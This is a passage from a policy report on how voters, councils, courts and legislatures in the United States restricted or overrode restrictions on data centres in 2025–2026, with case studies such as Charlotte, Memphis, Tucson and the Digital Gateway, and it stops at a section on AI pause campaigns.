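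- disputed siting decisions and secrecy (34.2%);
- political opposition to data centres (13%);
- the accountability of politicians and companies (8%).

The labels were reasonably accurate. Two engineers checked a subset of 300 posts, and the model agreed with them 83% as well as they agreed with each other. But the rules inflated the count of opposed posts, because a post that only reported the rejection of a data centre counted as opposed. Reddit's users also differ from the general public, and the percentages are shares of arguments, not of people. A few very active threads could account for much of a topic.

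### How many people object to AI itself

None of the four Reddit topics is about the dangers of AI, though a comment that mentioned both water and AI may have been counted under resources. In Gallup's open-ended survey, concerns about AI made up most of the remaining answers after resources, pollution, local life and costs. TrueDot's 15% is the clearest figure, and it could include people worried about losing their jobs as well as people who fear losing control of AI. OpenAI, TrueDot's client, also has an interest in the answer, since it can offer to pay for electricity but can't easily reassure people who object to its product.

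Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share of respondents who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If growing fear of AI had caused the rise in opposition, that share should probably have risen too. People who were already uneasy about AI may have started to connect it with data centres, but something else would have had to prompt them, such as a proposal nearby or news of a dispute.

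Many more people are uneasy about AI than oppose data centres because of it. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but perhaps one in seven voters names AI's harms as their main worry about data centres.

### What a "no" vote can stop

Voters can reject a project by a large majority after it has already collapsed. Wilmington's council rezoned about 546 acres for a data centre in February 2026, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezonings in November. But the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. The petition may have contributed to that, or the money may have run out. The vote came too late to affect that project, though it could deter the next developer.

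Several other measures had little immediate force. Ten were advisory, and some of Maine's moratoria last only six months. Alhambra, California, voted to entrench a ban it already had.

Even a binding vote against a data centre may leave the industry as large as before, because the developer can build in another state, and many of those who voted against it may not mind. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. At least a quarter of the voters therefore opposed a data centre in their town without opposing data centres nationally.

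## Case reports: what happened to particular data-centre projects

Like Wilmington, other local governments have paused data centres too late, after the largest local projects had secured the right to go ahead. A moratorium can affect a project only if the developer still needs a permission that the moratorium covers, so the timing of permits often matters more than the size of the council's majority.

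### Pauses that left the largest projects alone

Charlotte, North Carolina, is the clearest example, because its planners listed which of the four projects in the pipeline a moratorium would stop (City of Charlotte, 2026). Staff presented this to councillors a week before the city council voted unanimously, on 8 June 2026, to stop accepting, processing and approving data-centre applications for 150 days.

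| Project | Expected power | Under the moratorium | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AREP Powerhouse | 300–500 megawatts (MW) | Exempt | Council approved its zoning plan in 2023 |
| Digital Moore's Chapel | 400 MW | Exempt | Council approved its zoning plan in 2025 |
| Digital Uptown | 12 MW | Exempt | Allowed by right and already in permitting |
| American Tower | 3 MW | Paused | Still needed a rezoning |

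The moratorium therefore held up less than half of one per cent of the planned capacity on the list.

State law left the council little choice but to exempt the three projects. In North Carolina a moratorium cannot stop a project that has a valid building permit, a complete application or an approved site plan, or whose developer has spent substantial sums in good faith relying on a valid approval. The exception is when the city has factual evidence of an imminent threat to public health or safety. Some council members wanted to freeze permitted projects anyway. Councilwoman Victoria Watlington replied that this could expose taxpayers to serious legal costs, and that the city should use the 150 days to find out whether hyperscale data centres pose such a threat (WSOC-TV's *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers* (2026)). Without that evidence, the city has no obvious way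 to stop the three projects.

The law also gives developers warning, because a North Carolina city that wants to pause development for more than 60 days must first announce and hold a public hearing. Charlotte's council took up the idea of a moratorium on 11 May and voted four weeks later. The deputy city manager told WFAE (2026), a local radio station, that any developer who submitted full construction plans before the moratorium took effect would be exempt.

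A moratorium's expiry date also matters, because a developer who needs another year to arrange electricity and finance loses nothing from a 150-day pause. On 26 October, however, Charlotte extended its moratorium to 18 October 2027 at the latest, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). American Tower's small data centre could now wait sixteen months for a decision, while construction can continue on the exempt projects, which are up to 170 times as large.

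Birmingham, Alabama, adopted a moratorium on large data centres but exempted the project that people were arguing about. Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, applied on 29 January 2026 for a permit to turn a 75-acre office site into an AI computing campus (Yellowhammer News' *Permit filed for multibillion-dollar, 75-acre data center in Birmingham*). On 3 March, the council unanimously adopted a 180-day moratorium on new or expanding data centres of 20 MW or more. Bowser reported in the *Birmingham Times* that the moratorium exempted the Nebius project and an expansion by another company, DC BLOX. By late April, Nebius's land had been bare for some time, and BirminghamWatch's *Battle Against Oxmoor Valley Data Center Fizzles but Residents Left With Concerns* (2026) described a campaign against the project that had run out of options.

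The pause gave Birmingham time to write permanent rules, which the council passed on 9 June. They set 20 requirements for data centres over 200,000 square feet or 30 MW, according to WBHM's *Data Center Dilemma* (2026). But the council dropped a draft provision that could have given residents a public hearing on each large project. Residents at the meeting overwhelmingly wanted it back, the Alabama Political Reporter (2026) reported. Like the model ordinance that the Massachusetts biotechnology industry promoted, the final rules gave the public fewer chances to stop a project.

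Nebius is also building in Independence, Missouri, on more than 400 acres. Opponents say in their petition, *Stop the Massive Nebius Data Center in Independence, MO*, that the campus could draw up to 800 MW. On 2 March 2026 the city council voted 5–2 for a financing package with $6.26 billion in tax breaks over 20 years, according to KCUR (2026), Kansas City's public radio station. That is nearly as much as the project's announced cost of $6.6 billion. The city exempted the project from its own 180-day moratorium, whereas in Charlotte the exemptions came from state law. The council had chosen to subsidise the project, so it probably would not have wanted to stop Nebius even if it could.

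Other cities have made similar exceptions. Tulsa, Oklahoma, paused new data centres but exempted the first two phases of Project Anthem, the only major project in the county's pipeline (Morgan, *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*). Oklahoma City adopted a moratorium on 21 April 2026 and within weeks voted 7–2 to exempt existing data centres with loads of 75 MW or less, with about 150 people from the industry at the meeting (OK Energy Today, *Oklahoma City offers data center exemptions*, 2026).

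### Memphis votes on a pause after SpaceXAI has arrived

Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, opened its first Memphis data centre in a former Electrolux factory in 2024. The city had already zoned the land for industry, so the council had no vote on the project. SpaceXAI now runs three data centres in the area. Blackmore (2026) reported in *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk's Data Center Boom* that news of a fourth surprised the city and led the council to consider a one-year pause.

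According to Hardiman in *Council committee passes data center pause*, the proposal would have blocked building permits and site plans for new data centres. It would not have affected those already running. Protect Our Aquifer, an environmental group that supported the pause, acknowledged this and wanted the time used to write rules on water, air pollution and public notice.

The Greater Memphis Chamber, which had helped bring SpaceXAI to the city, told the council that a moratorium would give up the city's leverage when it was greatest. In a statement quoted by the Memphis Flyer, the Chamber said that Memphis has the power, water and infrastructure that many other places lack. But if such sites are that scarce, a developer has good reason to wait a year for one, so the Chamber's argument, if anything, suggests that Memphis could pause development without losing its leverage.

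On 20 October 2026 a proposed moratorium on new data centres in Memphis failed on a 6–6 council vote. The council then voted 7–5 to halt approvals for 135 days while it reviewed its zoning and other rules, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*. That report and Gainor and Reiss (2026), in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*, say the failed moratorium would have lasted 18 months, while CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026) says one year.

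If the shorter halt runs from the day of the vote, it will end in early March 2027. A delay of four and a half months is unlikely to change the plans of a developer who needs more than a year to build. The halt will matter mainly if the council uses it to end the automatic right to build data centres on industrial land, which SpaceXAI used.

### Tucson refuses Project Blue, and the developer stays

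Project Blue continued at the same site after Tucson rejected it. Beale Infrastructure planned up to ten buildings on 290 acres outside the city limits, with a first phase costing $3.6 billion. Pima County authorised the rezoning in June 2025 (City of Tucson's *Project Blue*), but Beale also wanted the city to annex the land and supply water. The city council refused both requests in August 2025.

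Within weeks, Beale was asking Tucson Electric Power to supply the same site under county rules (Arizona Luminaria, 2025). It also changed the cooling technology, presumably because it could no longer count on the city's water. That change apparently led Amazon, the intended customer, to withdraw (Construction Reporter, *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward, But Perhaps Without Amazon*). In December the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, approved the electricity contract four to one. An opponent told the Arizona Daily Star that the developers had acknowledged at the meeting having no one to run the data centres. Site work had nevertheless begun by April 2026 (Schutte, 2026, *Site Work Begins at Project Blue Data Center Near Houghton and I-10*).

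The refusal therefore made Beale give up a design and probably lose a very large customer, and it may have saved the city some water. Tucson also lost its bargaining position. The city had a draft development agreement with Beale, which it could have used to set terms, and annexation would have brought the site within its tax base. Now Tucson will have the data centre on its edge with little control over it. A city in this position can stop a project only if the county also refuses it or the developer needs something the city owns.

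### The Digital Gateway, approved and then undone in court

The Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, is the largest project that opponents have defeated, and they did so after the county had approved it. In December 2023, after a 27-hour meeting, the county's supervisors rezoned farmland beside the Manassas battlefield for the project. The developers, QTS and Compass, planned up to 37 buildings totalling 22 million square feet. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, which opposed the project, estimated that it would have needed 3 to 6 gigawatts (All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026)). Even the lower figure is about half the data-centre capacity that opened worldwide in 2025, although the Gateway would have taken years to fill.

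A homeowners' association, local residents and the American Battlefield Trust sued in January 2024. They won in the county's circuit court in August 2025 and again in the Virginia Court of Appeals on 31 March 2026. The appeal court found three faults in how the county had announced the hearing, as Williams Mullen's *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026) explains:

- it had not published two newspaper notices at least six days apart;
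- it had not made the proposed ordinances available to read when the notices appeared;
- it had held the hearing too soon after the last notice.

These faults made the rezonings void from the start, so the developers had no valid approval to base a vested right on. Compass gave up its 800 acres that spring. QTS ended its part on 2 July and withdrew its appeal to the state's supreme court.

The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) attributes the project's failure to faulty newspaper notices. Betsy Merritt, a lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, thinks public opposition killed it. By the time of the ruling, voters had removed the supervisors who supported the project, and Merritt says the new board would not have approved it again. Both causes seem to have been necessary. The approval would probably have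 survived if the notices had been correct, since Virginia courts defer to local governments on the merits of a rezoning. Even after the ruling, the county could have published correct notices and voted again if the board had still supported the project.

The new board's behaviour mostly supports Merritt. The county did spend $1.6 million defending the rezonings in court, according to News From The States. But on 7 July, five days after QTS withdrew, the board refused another very large data-centre plan, the Dulles South Innovation Center (Williams (2026), in *Prince William County Votes Against Massive Data Center Plan*). The board could also afford to refuse, because the county expects about $550 million in data-centre revenue in its 2027 budget without the Gateway, up from $65 million in 2020.

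QTS is still investing elsewhere in Virginia, including $5 billion in the centre of the state, according to Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026). The company's announcement does not link that money to the lost campus. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, says investment is shifting more generally towards Texas and the Midwest, which he attributes to local opposition and the availability of power. The county's long-term plan for the land still allows data centres, so another developer could apply if the politics changed.

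### Lawsuits over pauses and approvals

Developers' lawsuits have had mixed results. The suit against Hill County, Texas, succeeded without a ruling, because the county replaced its moratorium with a new approval procedure (K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026)). In Nashville, a subsidiary of DC BLOX had applied to build near the zoo when the council adopted a moratorium and agreed to take the land by compulsory purchase. The company sued in federal court, but the city did not back down and the judge dismissed the case. The company said it would file an amended complaint. Birmingham, by contrast, exempted DC BLOX's expansion there.

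Legal power may explain the difference between Hill County and Nashville. A county with no zoning power and a small budget can be defeated by the threat of a large claim long before a judge considers it. Similar disputes are unresolved in Chatham County, North Carolina, and in Eagan, Minnesota, where a data-centre owner argues that the city had no authority to adopt its one-year moratorium (MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026)).

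Residents have also sued, and their largest victory is over the Digital Gateway. The three women who tried to force a vote on Nebius's tax breaks in Independence lost within weeks. In Birmingham, residents asked a court to halt construction of the Nebius project, arguing that the city's zoning ordinance does not authorise it. Although the city had paused large data centres, it joined the company and its builder in defending this one. They argued in the *Defendants’ Joint Brief Regarding Threshold Dispositive Issues Precluding Preliminary Injunctive Relief* that the residents should have used the city's own appeal procedures first.

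The Virginia ruling makes it easier for neighbours to sue, because even people who had spoken at the hearing could challenge the way the county advertised it. But it does little for people who object to AI in general, because each plaintiff had to own or occupy property near the site and show a harm that the wider public did not share, such as noise, traffic or damage to a well. State legislators have since relaxed one of the notice rules that the county broke, so future opponents will have one fewer ground for a challenge.

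### What developers conceded, and who can hold them to it

Birmingham's 20 requirements are the firmest concessions in these disputes because they are part of the zoning code, and the city can refuse a permit to a developer who doesn't meet them. They apply to future projects but not to Nebius. A pause that exempts the current project usually protects residents near the next data centre rather than those who protested against the first.

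Memphis has agreed to spend 25% of the tax revenue from SpaceXAI's first site on neighbourhoods within five miles. This came to $3.3 million in the 2026 financial year, and a proposal on the council's agenda would spend $1.4 million of it on home repairs and other help with housing. The promise is easy to enforce because the council controls the money. But the money comes out of the city's tax revenue, and the company makes no extra payment.

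SpaceXAI has said more than once that it will resume work on a plant to recycle water for its data centres, but in August Protect Our Aquifer was still asking for a detailed schedule and a completion date. According to the Memphis Flyer, councillor Philip Spinosa has proposed conditions on water, electricity costs and local jobs for future projects. These will take effect only if the council passes them.

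Beale's promises in Tucson are weaker still. The company pledged to match all of Project Blue's electricity use with renewable energy and to invest $15 million locally. According to the construction newsletter AZBEX, Pima County's administrator said there was no agreement on how Beale would develop the clean energy, who would pay for it, when it would arrive or who would verify it. The electricity contract is legally binding, but the city and county don't control it; state officials and judges decide on the rates. The state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, has asked a court to overturn the Arizona Corporation Commission's approval of the contract, objecting to a clause that lets the utility and Beale set rates between themselves (Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*).

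Cambridge got firmer commitments from Biogen in 1981 than Independence or Memphis got from data-centre developers, because Biogen still needed the city's permission. Independence had already granted its tax breaks, and Memphis had given SpaceXAI the right to build before anyone on the council knew the company was coming.

### Why these disputes can't give a success rate

Following a single project can establish the order of events, which tables of restrictions and cancellations often misstate. In Lansing, Michigan, Deep Green withdrew its plan for a downtown data centre in April 2026. The city council passed a 182-day moratorium on data centres in July, by seven votes to one (Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026)). The moratorium therefore can't have caused the withdrawal, but the months of argument before the withdrawal might have.

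One well-documented case can also disprove a general claim. Charlotte's own list shows that a city moratorium does not always stop the data centres planned there, and Project Blue shows that a city's refusal is not always final.

These cases can't give a meaningful success rate for opponents. Of the six main disputes here, only the Digital Gateway ended with the project abandoned, but replacing Charlotte with Lansing would double the rate from one in six to two in six. If projects were weighted by electricity, the Gateway's 3 to 6 gigawatts would outweigh the projects in Charlotte and Independence combined. The cases also leave out projects that nobody opposed and counties that adopted restrictions when no project had been proposed.

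The count would also depend on the date. The Digital Gateway was an approved project in January 2024, but by July 2026 it was no longer going ahead. In August 2025 Project Blue's opponents appeared to have won, but eight months later there was construction equipment on the site.

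## State and national law: when higher governments override local restrictions or adopt them

In 2025 higher governments mainly moved to override local control. West Virginia removed it for data centres that the state certifies, and the U.S. House of Representatives voted to stop states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. By the summer of 2026 most new state laws and orders supported local control, and several Republicans who had voted for the ten-year ban were sponsoring bills to protect local zoning.

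### The ten-year ban that passed the House

On 22 May 2025 the House passed its version of President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One section would have barred states and their "political subdivisions", which include towns and counties, from enforcing for ten years any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

The section did not mention data centres, so its effect on zoning would have depended on how courts read its definitions. It defined an "artificial intelligence system" to include any hardware or utility that ran even partly on AI. The advocacy group Center for American Progress Action, in *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, argues that this definition covered data centres. The bill exempted laws that streamline zoning and permitting to help AI, and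 the group points out that this exemption makes sense only if the bill otherwise covered zoning rules. The group was attacking Republican candidates in the 2026 elections, but the National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislators of both parties, had given the same warning before the House voted.

This reading is plausible but not certain. The bill also exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology, so a noise limit for all industrial buildings would probably have survived, but a moratorium on AI data centres might not have. A moratorium on all data centres would have been harder to classify, since many store files or run websites. Small counties might have given up before a court decided, as Hill County did.

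The Senate removed the section on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to one. Governors and attorneys general of both parties had mainly wanted to keep their own laws on matters such as child safety and deepfakes. Local opposition to data centres can't explain much of the vote, because few local restrictions existed yet.

### Why presidential orders leave zoning alone

Trump's July 2025 order on federal permits applies to data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power, cost at least $500 million or protect national security, according to MultiState. It also requires the Commerce Department to offer them financial support. A president can instruct federal agencies, but would need an act of Congress to override a county's zoning code. Congress has passed laws that limit local control over interstate gas pipelines and mobile phone masts, but no comparable law for data centres.

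In December 2025 Trump signed another order, which called for a federal law to override state AI laws. The order exempted state rules on data-centre infrastructure, except where general permitting reforms would affect them. Center for American Progress Action suggests that the administration may have known how unpopular overriding those rules would be.

Local control does not extend to federal land. A critic interviewed by Heatmap accused the federal government of making "an end run around zoning" by allowing a data centre on a site near Boulder City, Nevada, that it had originally authorised for solar power.

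Congress has also struggled to pass narrower help for the industry. The Protect American AI Act would have limited lawsuits over data centres' environmental reviews. The House Judiciary Committee dropped it from consideration after Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, objected that "no industry deserves special treatment under the law", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

### West Virginia takes the decision and most of the money

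West Virginia's House Bill 2014 exempts certified data centres from local building permits, inspections and licence requirements as well as zoning (West Virginia Division of Economic Development, *High Impact Data Center Program*, 2025). According to Tony's *Input on data centers sought* (2025), the law also diverts most of the property tax revenue from these data centres away from local bodies, at an estimated cost of millions to counties and school districts. A county therefore cannot refuse a certified data centre and loses most of the usual benefit of hosting one.

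In *West Virginia Code §5B-2-21A*, the legislature justified state control of data centres by finding that their effects, including energy use and regional growth, "transcend local borders". In 2026 two delegates proposed limits on water use, protection against higher electricity rates and a 500-foot buffer around each site. Other House Republicans objected that no developer would come to the state under these rules, according to News From The States.

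The seed-preemption laws of 2005 and 2006 followed a handful of county bans, but West Virginia preempted local data-centre restrictions in April 2025, when hardly any existed. Its legislators were trying to attract the industry before residents had organised against it.

Texas has restrained its counties without a new law. When Hood County considered a moratorium, a state senator wrote that the county had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action. The commissioners then rejected the proposal, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures article (2026). *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that other states have made local governments decide on permits faster or narrowed the grounds for refusing them.

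### Maine's veto

In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium on data centres. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped those larger than 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on 24 April because of one project in the town of Jay.

Governor Mills supported a data-centre moratorium in principle and would have signed LD 307 if it had exempted the town of Jay, according to her office in *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. A paper mill that closed in 2023 had provided about 22% of Jay's tax base, and the town had worked for two years on a plan to put a $550 million data centre there. The developers promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones.

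The Maine State Chamber of Commerce had asked for the veto. The bill's supporters needed two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto, but won only 72–65 in the House and lost 20–11 in the Senate, as Kail reported in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban*. The House vote largely followed party lines, with Democrats supporting the bill, according to The Maine Wire (2026).

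Mills was defending the wish of one town, Jay, to have a data centre. A statewide moratorium overrides towns like Jay, just as West Virginia's law overrides places that want to refuse data centres. Georgia's HB 1059 would override local choice explicitly by forbidding local governments to permit any data centre until December 2028.

### Pauses in New York and Texas

New York's legislature passed a one-year data-centre moratorium on 4 June 2026, having cut it from three years. Governor Kathy Hochul then imposed a pause by executive order instead. The bill would have covered data centres above 20 MW, while Hochul's order applies only above 50 MW and exempts projects that already have permits (The Real Deal, *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction*, 2026). The order suspends state environmental permits for up to a year. More than 12 GW of large projects, including data centres,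 were waiting for grid connections in the state (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026).

Some direct evidence indicates that local opposition influenced the legislature. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) reports that on 3 June hundreds of residents of Tonawanda, near Buffalo, attended a meeting about a proposed 300 MW data centre, and that their state assemblymember, Bill Conrad, responded by promising to cosponsor a moratorium. It also reports that St. Lawrence County had urged all its municipalities two days earlier to consider moratoria. Legislators had introduced the moratorium bill well before either event, so local pressure may have added votes without creating the proposal.

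Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered the Texas halt to new grid connections on 3 August. Gina Hinojosa, his Democratic opponent in the November election, had called for a moratorium in July. The state stopped far more development than Hood County could have, months after one of its senators threatened the county over a much smaller pause.

Most other states that considered a moratorium got no further than a proposal. The Rockefeller Institute counted 14 states with moratorium bills by June. In 12 of those states, no chamber was recorded as having passed one. The figure of 12 may be one too high, because ION Analytics (2026) reports that Vermont's legislature also passed a moratorium, which the governor vetoed. The bills differed greatly in scope. Virginia's would have applied to data centres from 1 MW, but those in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin started at 100 MW, so they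 would still have allowed a 90 MW data centre.

The elections may revive some of these proposals. Hinojosa won in Texas, Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine, and all three had called for a pause. Ruddock reported that candidates who wanted a pause until their states had written rules were also ahead in Kansas and Alaska on 5 November. A new governor can try to act by order, as Hochul and Abbott did, but a lasting moratorium needs the legislature. Ohio's voters may vote in 2027 on a proposed ban on data centres of 25 MW or more, if organisers get it onto the ballot.

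### Laws that charge data centres for their power

States have been much more willing to make data centres pay for their electricity supply than to stop them. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on a substation and power lines for one data centre. If it recovers the money from 500,000 customers, each pays $400 over time. Under new state laws, the data centre pays instead, usually through a separate tariff for very large users.

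Florida, Tennessee and Oklahoma passed such laws in May 2026 and New Jersey did so in July, according to *Data Center Legislation* (2026), a survey by the law firm McGuireWoods. New Jersey also lets a data centre reduce its obligations by paying for storage or energy efficiency for other customers. The big technology companies had promised in March to cover the cost of new generation for their data centres, but no one can enforce that pledge. A federal bill to protect ratepayers, H.R. 9340, passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously in July.

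These laws respond to the worry that voters mentioned most in TrueDot's survey. They may help the industry, since a town that feared higher bills has less reason to refuse a data centre if the developer is paying. They will slow construction only if the extra cost makes projects unprofitable, which seems unlikely for companies that planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026. WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026) predicts lawsuits over higher electricity rates for data centres.

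Some states have strengthened local control at the same time. South Dakota's law forbids the state to override local rules that limit or prohibit data centres of 10 MW or more (Haiar, 2026, *Data center restrictions signed into South Dakota law*). Florida's law confirms local authority over land use. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro's order of August 2026 withholds state permits for large data centres until a developer has every local approval. McGuireWoods thinks this effectively gives communities a veto. But a later legislature can repeal South Dakota's guarantee, and a later governor can withdraw Shapiro's order.

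### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. Unlike the local restrictions, it is explicitly about AI. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. They also quote several heads of AI companies who have said they would support slowing down if others did too.

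The bill covers any data centre used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any data centre that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack, because such equipment is typical of AI computing.

The bill would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade these data centres from the day it became law. Most local moratoria spare projects that already have permits, but this one would stop construction already under way. The ban on upgrades would plausibly cover replacing old chips with faster ones. Companies could still train AI models on the computers they had.

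The moratorium has no end date. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the wealth that AI companies generate;
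- new data centres do not raise consumers' electricity or utility bills;
- they do not worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- affected communities can approve or reject them;
- they receive no government subsidies;
- they create union jobs with strong labour standards.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. McGuireWoods describes the bill as a pause until studies of environmental and economic effects are complete, but completing the studies would not lift it. The conditions would be hard to meet, since almost any large building does some harm to the environment. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them.

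The bill would also require the energy secretary to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's finances, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines for breaking the moratorium.

Its last section would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI to any country without comparable laws, which at present probably means nearly every country. The ban would make it harder for companies to move their data centres abroad.

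Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, objects that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth. This worry is reasonable because companies that already own data centres would face less new competition.

### Republican bills to protect local zoning

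Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the Local Control Protection Act (H.R. 9262) in June 2026. It would stop developers of data centres of 20 MW or more from challenging a local zoning refusal in federal court if the local body had voted on the record and issued written findings. Federal agencies could not approve permits for a project while its developer was suing over a refusal. Developers who wanted federal data-centre tax credits would need an enforceable agreement with the local government on taxes, roads, utilities and noise, according to *Local Control Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA.

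The bill addresses a real problem, since a small township may be unable to afford a long lawsuit. But developers could still sue in state courts, which decide most zoning disputes. The bill might not have helped Hill County either, because the county had paused all data centres rather than refusing a particular one.

In August Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026), H.R. 10119. It would bar federal agencies from overriding state or local zoning for data centres on non-federal land, or from making federal money conditional on states or localities giving up their zoning power. Federal agencies already have little power to do most of what the bill would prohibit. It would not restrain state legislatures, so West Virginia's law would stand.

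Bresnahan and Barrett had both voted for the House bill with the ten-year ban, as had Tom Kean, the only cosponsor of Bresnahan's bill. Local opposition is the most likely reason for their change of position. Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* described Bresnahan as one of the most endangered Republicans in the House, and all three were seeking re-election. The bill is unlikely to pass, though, so promising to protect local zoning commits them to little.

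| Federal measure | Main effect | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state and local AI rules | Might have overridden local data-centre restrictions | Senate removed it, July 2025 |
| S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 (Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez) | National moratorium on AI data centres | Referred to committees, March and June 2026 |
| H.R. 9340 | Protects electricity customers from data centres' costs | Passed committee unanimously, July 2026 |
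| H.R. 9262 (Bresnahan) | Shields local refusals from federal lawsuits | Referred to committees, June 2026 |
| H.R. 10119 (Barrett) | Stops federal agencies from overriding local zoning | Referred to committee, August 2026 |

Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Fracking: New York and Denton

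States have overridden some local bans on fracking, which extracts gas by breaking up rock underground, and adopted others. More than 150 New York municipalities had banned or paused fracking by June 2014, when the state's highest court upheld bans in the towns of Dryden and Middlefield. That December, Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a statewide ban, citing health risks. But the state had allowed no large-scale fracking since 2008 while it studied the effects, so the towns helped make an existing pause permanent.

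Denton, Texas, banned fracking in November 2014 with about 59% of the vote. The state's oil and gas association sued the next day. In May 2015 Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 40, which reserved most regulation of oil and gas to the state. Denton repealed its ban a month later.

New York had many local bans and almost no fracking industry to lose. Texas earned billions of dollars from oil and gas taxes, and Denton was the first city there to ban fracking. Because the two states differed in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

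### What decides the direction

Party control seems to affect whether a state will consider a complete halt more than whether it will override its towns. Democratic legislatures passed the moratoria in Maine and New York, and the three governors-elect who want a pause are Democrats. But a Democratic governor vetoed Maine's bill, Abbott, a Republican, halted grid connections in Texas, and Republican governments in South Dakota and Florida protected local authority.

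The effect of industry spending is harder to assess, because companies spend most where they expect opposition. Culpepper's theory suggests that lobbying works best when the public isn't paying attention. West Virginia fits this theory, since it passed its law before data centres became a national issue. The poor results of the industry's campaign spending in November 2026 also fit.

The number of places that have already acted probably matters too. Restrictions in four Californian counties alarmed legislators in other states about GM crops, but were too few to make a ban on local rules politically risky. Overriding local data-centre restrictions now would be harder, because a legislature would be taking power from hundreds of communities, many of them Republican. However, the number of restrictions also reflects how unpopular data centres are, and legislators might respond to public opinion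 even if no town had acted.

Revenue may be the most underrated factor in whether states override local restrictions. Local governments usually collect property tax from data centres, while many states exempt the computers from sales tax. Ruddock cites a projection that Texas's exemption will cost the state $3.3 billion. A state that gives up this revenue has less financial reason to override a town that refuses a data centre. West Virginia gave itself a reason by redirecting the property tax to the state. Virginia's new tax on data centres' electricity use could have a similar effect, because the state will now lose revenue whenever a local government refuses one.

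### The case for overriding local refusals

Supporters of overriding local restrictions argue that local governments will refuse too many data centres, because the burdens fall on neighbours while the benefits spread across the country. The argument is sound but incomplete, because pollution and demand on the grid also cross local borders. Cross-border effects therefore justify regulation by a higher government as much as they justify forcing a town to accept a project.

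A county's refusal could weaken the whole country in its competition with China if computing power helps decide which country leads in AI and AI has military uses. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez reject the idea that the United States should try to win such a race, and their export ban is meant to stop the race. Anyone who accepts the idea still has to show that local refusals are depriving the country of much computing power, and neither the construction totals nor Miklian's study shows that so far.

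The complaint about a patchwork of rules is weaker for data centres than it was for seeds or is for AI models, which companies sell in all fifty states. A data centre stands on one site, so its developer needs to satisfy only the governments responsible for that site. But the power line that supplies it may cross several counties, and any of them could block the line. A state that wanted to limit local vetoes without abolishing them could start by taking over decisions on transmission lines and letting each community decide on the building.

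## What the evidence implies for campaigns for AI safety or a pause

Most opponents of data centres want to protect their electricity bills, water or neighbourhood. AI safety campaigners worry instead that companies will build AI systems nobody can control. Some want an AI pause, meaning a halt or slowdown in developing more capable models, and in 2026 they have argued over whether to join the fight against data centres. Much of the argument depends on how companies, voters and legislatures react to local restrictions, so the history of rDNA, GM crops and data centres is directly relevant.

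### What a pause needs and what a moratorium provides

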